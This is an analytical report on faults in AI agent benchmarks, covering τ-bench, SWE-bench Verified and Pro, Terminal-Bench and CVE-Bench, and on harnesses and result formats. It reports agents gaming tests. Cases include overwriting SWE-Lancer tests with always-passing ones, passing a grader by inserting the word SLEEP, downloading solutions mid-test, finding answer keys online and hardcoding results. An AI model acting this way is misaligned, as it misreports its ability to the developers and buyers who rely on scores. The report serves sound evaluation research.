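Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some flaws understated agents' performance, and others could overstate it. OSWorld's broken tasks understated one agent's performance on the Chrome section by 28 points. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them with a test that always passes without needing the password.

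The paper's main finding is that such faults can misstate performance by "up to 100% in relative terms". Cases like the do-nothing agent, which earned none of its score, best illustrate that figure. It doesn't mean that published scores are typically wrong by nearly that much, because most of these experiments show how an agent could exploit the faults, and an ordinary agent may never try.

The percentages are much less informative than the faults. Every check counts the same, so SWE-Lancer gets 80 per cent for task validity and finishes well above WebArena, even though an agent can score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer without doing any task and WebArena's measured error is about five points at most. τ-bench gets full marks for task validity, which includes a check on the answer key, although nearly half of its airline tasks have known faults. A tick evidently doesn't mean that somebody has worked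 through every answer.

The checklist is more convincing as a tool for builders. Zhu and colleagues used it during the development of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The grader only searched the log for the SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, which inflated the results by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 per cent.

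Both CVE-Bench faults are fixed, and Sierra has repaired many of τ-bench's wrong answers. But Sierra's announcement does not mention the do-nothing problem, and correcting the answer key can't solve it. Correcting the certificate task may have made it worse, because the right outcome there is now an unchanged database. Three other corrections in the Amazon audit have the opposite effect, because they require a change where the old key required none. A real fix would have the grader check that the agent looked up the booking and refused the customer's request. For SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and WebArena, Zhu and colleagues document the faults but no repairs. OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

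### Old scores and new versions

Scores published before a benchmark is repaired may not be comparable with later ones. GPT-5, for example, has scores of both 45 and 79 per cent on nominally the same airline tasks. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a computer, has the clearest rule for deciding whether old scores still count. Its maintainers give each version three numbers. A change to the first number means that the tasks, tools or time limits have changed, so the agents need a fresh run. A change to the second means that only the grader has changed, so the maintainers can regrade saved work. A change to the third leaves old scores valid.

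Under this rule, correcting the certificate in the answer key would only require regrading, but rewriting a customer's script would require a new run because the conversation might go differently. Most of Amazon's repair to the airline tasks would also require new runs.

New runs can be expensive. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists the cost of testing 17 models on the 70 tasks of a related benchmark. The total is about $64,000, including more than $14,000 for one model. Grants from four model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI) and the non-profit Laude Institute supported the leaderboard runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Without these grants, the old, faulty scores might well have stayed up longer, but the grants also mean that companies ranked by the benchmark help pay to correct it.

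### Open contribution at Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench also lets outsiders write the tasks. The call for version 3.0 was open to anyone with a realistic, difficult piece of paid computer work that a program could check. A contributor compares the idea with a published rubric, posts it for the maintainers' approval, builds the task and then revises it with reviewers. According to the release announcement, a language model screens the proposal, and a reviewer and a senior reviewer examine it. The task then goes through automated code checks and trial runs, including one with the reference solution to show that the task is possible and one with an agent that tries to cheat.

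The call asked for 100 tasks, and the first release had 74, from more than 100 contributors and reviewers. The announcement doesn't include a count of rejected proposals. The nearest figure comes from a separate project by the same community, which picked 100 candidate tasks from more than 30 existing agent benchmarks. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one rejected task, the simulation never sent the events the agent was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. A table of scores doesn't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one, so builders who pick tasks for difficulty are also more likely to pick broken ones.

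Even careful review before release leaves many faults to fix afterwards. The community found several problems in version 1.0 of Terminal-Bench, and version 2.0 was partly a response to them. In May 2026 the maintainers repaired 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks, or 31 per cent. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for a different database language. Version 3.0 had a much stricter review, yet for version 4.0 the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and dropped two more over unresolved quality or compatibility problems, about 28 per cent of the original 74. The newer tasks are more complicated, so the similar rates don't prove that the stricter review failed, but they do suggest that a benchmark of this kind needs maintenance for as long as people use it. The maintainers publicly sort fault reports into true and false, so contributors can at least see why a report was rejected.

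### Contributors from outside AI research

Programmers can correct a programming benchmark, but they may not notice that a biology task is unrealistic. *Terminal-Bench-Science* asks working scientists to submit computing tasks from their own research, such as classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain. Its organisers post every proposal publicly, and an expert in the field makes the final evaluation. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completes 68.1 per cent of the 70 tasks in version 0.1.

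This is good evidence that people outside AI research can write demanding tests for agents. But the scientists must be able to package their work as software with a checkable answer, and the organisers exclude open-ended work such as forming hypotheses. One of the project's three leaders is affiliated with both Stanford and Anthropic, so the project is not wholly separate from developers.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) looks for ways to bring public input into AI. Its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that no laboratory or university can write tests for every place where people use AI. Its examples include Taiwanese activists who want policy proposals summarised without partisan bias, and Mexican domestic violence networks that need to know whether a system can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish. CIP's website, Weval, lets such groups write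 their own prompts and rubrics, then combines the results into shared leaderboards. Writing these takes more work than voting for the better of two answers, as the public does on the site Arena, but it also captures knowledge that a vote can't.

CIP reports no results for agents, and its examples are mostly about what a model writes. An agent test also needs an environment, tools and a way to check what changed, which few community groups could build. But the passengers' group that wants agents to ask before changing a booking could probably write that as a criterion and apply it to saved τ-bench conversations, without using the simulated airline. If the logs were public, the group wouldn't need Sierra's permission, though others might not quote its score. Similarly, whoever sets the weights on a combined leaderboard decides how much the Mexican networks' test counts.

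### Who does the correcting

The people who correct a benchmark don't represent everyone it affects. Most airline passengers have never heard of τ-bench, which includes airline customer service tasks. Terminal-Bench's contributors need programming skills, spare time and English, and the weekly meeting for version 3.0 began at 9 a.m. in California, which is midnight or later in Beijing.

Credit also goes mainly to new tasks. Under Terminal-Bench's early *Contributing* rules, a task earned two points, and a contributor with six points was eligible to be a co-author of the paper. The rules set no fixed reward for finding a fault, although project leaders could award points at their discretion. Version 3.0 lists contributors by how many of their tasks the maintainers accepted. Yet Park (2026), drawing on experience at the data company Turing, writes in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* that validating a task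 costs more than building it. Unpaid reviewers are therefore likely to be scarce, and companies can afford to fill the gap. Scale AI, another data company, describes itself as one of the largest contributors to version 3.0. Park says that Turing applies the same design principles when it builds training data, so the overlap between training and testing can arise in open projects too.

Developers are among the most active in correcting benchmarks. Work by the Chinese developer Z.ai contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench's May 2026 release, and Amazon and Anthropic helped repair τ-bench. Developers have the staff, the logs and a strong reason to investigate why their model failed. So far the published results do not show them favouring their own models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from the May repairs, and Amazon's audit helped OpenAI's GPT-5 most.

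Honest corrections can still bias a score, because developers have more reason to investigate failures than passes. Suppose an agent can do 60 per cent of the work in a 100-task benchmark, but ten tasks have a fault that fails every agent and another ten have a fault that passes every agent. The agent scores 48 on the 80 sound tasks, 0 on the first faulty ten and 10 on the second, for a total of 58. If developers report only the faults that lower their scores, the maintainers will repair the first ten tasks and the score will rise to 64. The score was two points too low and is now four points too high, even though every repair was correct. All three models in the Amazon audit scored higher after the repairs, as did most of the agents in Terminal-Bench's May release. These increases are consistent with the old versions having been unfair to agents, but also with people having looked mostly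 for that kind of unfairness. University researchers, who had no model to defend, found that a do-nothing agent could pass tasks.

Maintainers who invite correction also have to publish the tasks, and sometimes the solutions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that one company's agent, ForgeCode, had repeatedly downloaded solutions from the internet before starting work, and they changed the scores for those attempts to zero. They now require a full log of every successful attempt on the version 2.0 leaderboard, and an automated judge checks the logs for such shortcuts. For version 4.0, they removed two tasks because solutions had become public. Logs can show that an agent downloaded a solution during the test, but not that its model saw the task in training. Keeping some tasks secret would help, but it would also hide their faults from outsiders.

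A corrected answer key might offer a partial check for memorization. A model that memorized the original airline tasks could keep issuing the $150 certificate after the key has changed, and repeated mistakes of this kind would be hard to explain any other way.

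## How a benchmark becomes the standard through use

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks had wrong answers for 21 months, and researchers kept publishing scores on them. People choose a benchmark partly because others already use it, so a faulty one can stay in use even when a better one exists. Economists have studied the same problem with keyboards, modems and video formats.

### Why it pays to use what others use

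A buyer can learn little from an agent's score of 60 per cent until rival agents have scores on the same test. Each developer that reports a score on a benchmark therefore makes the benchmark more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts benchmarks among the most influential coordination devices in AI research, because scores guide what researchers work on and which models people choose.

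Suppose a benchmark is worth its own quality plus one point for each other developer that uses it. The old benchmark has quality 2 and the new one has quality 5. A developer has ten peers, all of them on the old benchmark:

| Peers who have moved | Worth of staying | Worth of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 4 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

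A developer gains by switching to the better benchmark only once four others have switched. If all eleven switched, each would have 15 points instead of 12, but the first to switch would drop to 5. So none of them switches, and the group is locked in to the worse benchmark.

Four developers could end the lock-in by switching together. Each would fall from 12 points to 8 at first, but a fifth would then gain by following, and each further switch would make the next more attractive. A single large developer might do the same if its scores matter to the others as much as those of four ordinary developers. It could also move the group to the worse benchmark, but that is harder, because if the group starts on the better benchmark, seven ordinary developers have to switch before the rest will follow. The group's choice is easiest to influence at the beginning. If the worse benchmark already has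 four users and the better one has none, the next developer gets 6 points from the worse one and 5 from the better.

The example leaves out any private stake in the result. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, include one in a game between two firms. Both firms do better with a common standard than without, but each gets an extra benefit, D, if its favourite wins. The firms will agree on a standard in a meeting if D is small, but each will push hard for its favourite if D is large. In the industries Farrell and Simcoe review, D comes from patents, existing investments or a head start on a new design. An agent developer might have a similar stake in a benchmark whose tasks resemble the work it already trains its agents to do.

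Firms can fight over a standard in the market, negotiate in a committee, follow a dominant player or use several standards at once. Following a dominant player is quick, but Farrell and Simcoe warn that such a player may be neither benevolent nor good at spotting the best technology. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee with a market in which one firm commits to a standard and the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixture, in which members talk but any of them may also act first, does better still. These results come from a simple model, though, and an agent benchmark may go out of date while a committee is still discussing it.

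Economists also disagree about how often markets get stuck. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Farrell and Simcoe cite critics who dispute the evidence and think that users will generally switch when switching is worthwhile. Lock-in is probably weaker for benchmarks than for keyboards, because a developer can report an old test and a new one side by side, which takes only some computing and staff time. Developers do report many benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found 416 in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. After it dropped benchmarks with results for fewer than three models, grouped versions together and applied other filters, 158 were left. Many of the others presumably had too few results to be much use for comparing models.

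### How concentrated benchmark use is

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied the years 2015 to 2020, before today's agents existed. Their main analysis covers 26,691 machine learning papers in 133 task areas, such as image classification. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same one. The median task area in 2020 had a Gini of 0.60, which by their method is the value for five datasets with 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 uses. After controlling for the size and age of each area, they found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 over the period. The estimated rise was smaller in language processing, where the direction of the change depended somewhat on the statistical model.

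In most areas, researchers mainly used datasets built for a different task, even though most areas had created more datasets than they borrowed. The dominant datasets came from a few elite institutions. Koch and colleagues also see advantages in this concentration, because a rich institution that pays for a dataset spares poorer ones the expense, and a common measure makes it easy to see who has made progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar imbalance in language datasets, with as many papers using the most popular 10 per cent as using the other 90 per cent.

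Newer evidence suggests that influence over benchmarks is still concentrated, even as more organisations build models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) counted more than 150 organisations that had released models by the end of 2024. It also gave each benchmark in a public registry of language model benchmarks an authority score, based on citations and, with less weight, GitHub stars, and divided the score among the authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient for authority was 0.89, and three countries produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks.

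The 0.89 isn't comparable with Koch's 0.60, which describes the use of datasets within one task area. It is also uncertain, because a language model inferred the authors' affiliations and the researchers did not merge different names for the same institution. Cebrian and colleagues also ran a simulation in which introducing new benchmarks faster reduced concentration, while harsher penalties for overfitting had little effect. None of these studies covers agents separately. Citations are also only a rough guide to what developers report when they launch a product, and the history of one coding benchmark is more informative about that.

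### The making of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench began in 2023 as an academic benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Two of the projects, Django and SymPy, supplied 54 per cent of the tasks, according to Willison (2026), *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Each task comes from a real problem report that the project's programmers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. At first the best model solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, and by August 2024 the best agents solved 20 per cent.

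OpenAI was using SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and suspected that broken tasks made its models look less able than they were. In one task, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning message with an exact wording that the bug report didn't mention.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company and the SWE-bench authors dealt with this. They drew 1,699 tasks at random and worked with 93 programmers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three programmers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any one of them removed the task. The programmers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks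 for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests, and the whole process removed 68.3 per cent, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the hardest as it could and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500. It admits that the filter probably removed some good tasks.

Zhu's slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, credit the vetting to 38 developers from OpenAI. OpenAI's own account differs and is the better source, since it describes the recruitment and OpenAI published the ratings.

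Both rating questions asked whether a task was unfair to the agent. The programmers could note in a free-text box that a test was too easy to fool, but they didn't rate every task on this. When researchers later added stronger tests that caught more wrong code, 24 per cent of the ranks in the top 50 of the leaderboard changed, according to Zhu's slides. The one-sided questions fit OpenAI's stated purpose, since a risk test that understates a model's ability could hide a danger. They also tend to raise scores, as one-sided fault reports do on other benchmarks. GPT-4o with the best public scaffold scored 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent on the new version. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had mostly removed impossible tasks.

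SWE-bench Verified largely avoided the lock-in problem that most new benchmarks face. It kept a familiar name, and SWE-bench's website presents it as a joint product with OpenAI. It was released as a replacement for the older sets, with a new harness that was easier to run, and a leading developer was already reporting scores on it. In terms of the worked example, it started with many of the old benchmark's users.

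SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard feature of model launches. Outside groups used it too. Princeton HAL, a university group, runs a leaderboard for it, and Epoch AI, a research institute, runs 484 of the 500 tasks on its own computers. The academic team behind the benchmark added a simple agent that scored 65 per cent with 100 lines of code, and a kit for training models to do software engineering. These additions made the benchmark more attractive to new users, although the kit also makes it easier to train models towards the test. Most of the scores that buyers saw still came from the models' developers. Willison welcomed the leaderboard's run of current models in February 2026 because, for once, the labs had not reported the results themselves.

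### How the standard ended

Four days later OpenAI withdrew its support. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. Its auditors took the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

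| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

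The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that had already proved hard. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. An honest agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit doesn't show how many tasks were faulty overall, because it excluded the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Tasks with tests that let wrong code pass would mostly be among those 362.

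The second problem was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one of OpenAI's own models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the original code, and Gemini recited a task's description and its solution. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, a separate model checked for leaks in the cases that OpenAI classed as strong contamination.

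These results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. The closest thing to an estimate comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, though it may have guessed some of them correctly. OpenAI had warned at the launch in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, but the benchmark was still a standard for 18 months.

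OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also ran Pro for a public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI audited Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI retracted its recommendation. By then Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects'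 saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

No benchmark has clearly replaced Pro. OpenAI named no successor but asked for experienced programmers to write new tests. The academic team behind SWE-bench has released CodeClash, which gives agents a goal instead of a list of tasks, and ProgramBench, which asks them to build software from scratch. The coding company Cognition has its own test, FrontierCode.

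SWE-bench Verified, the old standard, is still in use. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" but still lists it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) drew its benchmarks partly from those that five developers used in recent model releases. The audit came out three months after OpenAI's advice, but it still included SWE-bench Verified and described it as one of the field's most-reported coding benchmarks.

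Wang and colleagues' results also suggest why switching to a new benchmark may disappoint. Their auditing agent found major faults in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent makes mistakes. Only 58.3 per cent of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 strictly matched faults that the maintainers had fixed, although some of the rest may be real faults that the maintainers had missed. Even so, faults seem to be common across benchmarks. The worked example assumes that everyone can see that the new benchmark has quality 5, but people discovered many of Pro's faults only after they had adopted it.

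### Leadership or self-interest

OpenAI helped make one coding standard, retired it, recommended another and then retracted that recommendation. There is a good case that this was leadership. The work required more than 5,000 ratings in 2024 and two large audits in 2026, which few universities could have paid for. OpenAI worked with the original authors and released the ratings and the rubric, so outsiders could check the selection. Its audit included evidence that its own model had memorised solutions. When its second choice proved faulty, it said so publicly. The 2024 release was close to the mixed arrangement that did best in Farrell and Saloner's model, in which discussion comes first and one strong player then makes a move.

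The argument that OpenAI acted out of self-interest rests mostly on timing. The 2024 filter doubled GPT-4o's score without any change to the model. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified when scores had almost stopped rising and turned to SWE-bench Pro, which left much more room for improvement. That benefits a company that sells new models, because it can show larger gains. OpenAI then dropped Pro when the best score had also reached about 80 per cent. While calling for more privately written tests, it cited its own benchmark, GDPval, as an example.

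Each of these facts also has an innocent explanation. A higher score on a risk test can bring a developer more scrutiny, so the 2024 filter did not purely benefit OpenAI. Broken tasks matter most when scores are high, because they then make up a large share of the tasks the best agents still fail, so an honest evaluator would have started to worry about them at about the same time as a self-interested one.

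Both motives probably influenced OpenAI, and they mostly led to the same decisions. This was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because removing impossible tasks and retiring a contaminated benchmark both served the people who rely on the scores. The one-sided rating questions are the weakest part of OpenAI's record, but the company openly stated its reason for them.

OpenAI's influence is still a concern. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person describes auditing all of SWE-Bench Pro alone and finding 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. They reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply, whereas OpenAI made the news when it reached a similar conclusion. But OpenAI couldn't dictate the outcome, since Artificial Analysis stopped using Pro before OpenAI did, and SWE-bench Verified stayed in use after OpenAI advised against it.

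Comparing how OpenAI's models ranked on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 would help to separate the two motives. If they ranked clearly higher on Pro, the recommendation would look more self-interested. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the rankings.

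## How shared test software and report formats make results comparable

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) open *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. One report used the official scaffold, which had changed in the meantime, and the other used its own. Both evaluations were reasonable, but neither report gave enough detail for a reader to compare them.

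### Why two honest scores disagree

The scaffold usually affects benchmark results the most. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Evaluators also differ in settings they may not think to report. One is temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies. Four harnesses that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1, and their prompts differ too. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, which is within the noise for such a short test. Agents are probably more sensitive to these settings, because a different reply early on can change the rest of the attempt.

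Some evaluators don't run every task. OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical problems. If an agent solves 334 of those 477, it scores 70 per cent, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent. A developer can also let an agent try each task many times and submit the attempt that a separate checker rates highest. Unless the cost is reported too, readers can't tell that result from a score based on single attempts.

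The computer and the connection to the model can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources, which is often larger than the gap between the top agents on a leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. The same saved work can also get a different score if the maintainers change the grader.

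### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much of this information appears in the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are older static tests, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. An auditor read each paper and its public code and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
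|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified the exact software environment. Several gave a label for it, but maintainers can later attach the same label to different software. A digest would avoid this because it is a code computed from the software's contents.

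The agents' mean is lower than the static tests' because of cost, failure counts and the details of the benchmark version. The paper partly attributes the gap to the scaffold field, which the static tests don't have. But that field averages 0.44, which is above the agents' overall mean, so leaving it out would lower the mean to 0.36.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both report their sampling method and a single attempt per task, and both omit the software that ran the open models, yet AgentBench got 1 for its settings and SWE-bench got 0.5. For two other agent benchmarks, the auditor relied on the abstract and the code repository because a web version of the paper failed to load. The mean scores are therefore a rough comparison of two small groups of papers, and they are weak evidence of what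 developers disclose at a product launch today.

The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the test harness should record the settings automatically, because reviewers can't easily notice when one is missing.

### What a common harness does

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton, has built such a harness. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), it accepts any scaffold callable through one standard function. The harness passes each task to the scaffold, runs the scaffold in its own environment, collects the answer and scores it using the benchmark's procedure. It also logs every call to the model and adds up the cost. Because it can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, evaluations that used to take weeks finish in hours.

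The team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

The models date from 2025, so their ranking is out of date, but the effect of the scaffold is still relevant. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, though their scores were only two points apart. OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's with Browser-Use, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left the score unchanged or lowered it.

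To learn how the agents got their scores, the team also had a language model search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and people checked a sample of the logs it flagged. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information online, agents found the answer key on the web in eight cases. On the two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In about 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so the test itself may have caused some of the failures. People checked only flagged logs, so they could identify false alarms but not any other shortcuts the model may have missed.

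Kapoor and colleagues also found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. Web benchmarks score this as zero, the same as declining to answer, although a customer would not see the two as equal.

Reading the logs also revealed that one scaffold in τ-bench's official code included examples from the test itself. The HAL team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. Faults in shared software affect everyone who uses it, so anyone else who used that scaffold would have had the same leak. A table of scores would not have revealed it. HAL publishes all its logs, so outsiders can look for other faults. Foundations and Princeton fund the project, and OpenAI gave it free use of its models.

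### Inspect

HAL mainly serves one leaderboard, whereas Inspect is a free toolkit for building all kinds of evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, released it in May 2024. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, describes an evaluation as having a dataset, a "solver" and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to a model or a complete scaffold, and evaluators can use an adapter to bring in agents built with other software. They can test a different model by changing the model name in the command. Inspect saves a log by default and includes a viewer for reading it.

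Nobody has to use Inspect, but it saves a lot of work. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 200 ready-made evaluations and more than 240 contributors to the main toolkit. Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, retired its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, which other government institutions have also adopted. AISI chose these examples itself, but Apollo's decision to give up its own working software is fairly good evidence of Inspect's appeal.

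The software also encourages detailed reporting. Epoch AI uses Inspect's viewer to publish the prompt, reply and score for every question in its own tests, which would take much more effort without a ready-made viewer. But using Inspect doesn't make two scores comparable. Two teams can get different results because they gave an agent different instructions, tools and time limits, though their logs should help to explain why.

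### A common format for results

Different harnesses store results differently, and many scores exist only in papers or announcements. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, count 31 formats. Their project offers a single format, programs that convert the output of Inspect and two other harnesses, and a public database. Each record states who ran the test and whether they were the developer, an outside body or the record's contributor. It also states which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, and it can include an agent's full log.

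For example, LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Researchers traced the difference to the harnesses, the software used to run the test. The database keeps both scores and shows how the runs differed. Contributors can't overwrite a record once the project has accepted it, so they have to make corrections openly.

The format came out of an informal consensus. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback, and about 110 gave looser comments. A field qualified if at least one source already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and they expected that others could supply it. The last condition is practical, but it could exclude a setting simply because developers refuse to disclose it. Core contributors met to settle disagreements, and the maintainers have the final say.

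The project accepts incomplete records, since it would otherwise lose most existing results. About 98 per cent of entries don't identify the service that ran the model. *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, a later account by project partner IBM Research, reports that the collection holds about 230,000 results. Reproducing them could cost up to $370,000, not counting the agent evaluations.

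A common format also makes it easier to find out why a rerun's results differ from the original's. Batzner and colleagues reran three language models on 14 static benchmarks and compared the results item by item with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official record for one model contained empty replies, all scored zero. On another, the two runs had selected different examples despite using the same recipe. But comparing results can't always reveal the cause, because some details of how a service runs a model are never recorded.

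### What the collected results leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use this database to show readers what is missing from a result. They screened 748 papers on evaluation practice, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations, which they arranged by stage from design to publication. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, although the abstract says ten. Their website answers four questions about the results:

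- Could somebody else rerun the test?
- How complete is the documentation?
- Who reported the score?
- Do other reports of the same result agree?

The site doesn't grade developers, and it has a plain-language view for people who don't run evaluations.

By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,955 in the paper's body and 101,843 in its abstract). Combining repeated reports leaves 50,461 entries, each for one model on one measure of one benchmark. Of these, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. For agents, the basic fields also include the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Every agent entry lacked both the plan and the limits.

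For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold. That proportion is worrying, but the threshold ignores random variation, and some mismatches may be errors by the matching software, which was right for only 77.4 per cent of the 200 benchmark names checked. The paper's own example is a pair of scores for Llama 3.2 on one test, 20.9 and 61.8 per cent, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the scores may be for different models.

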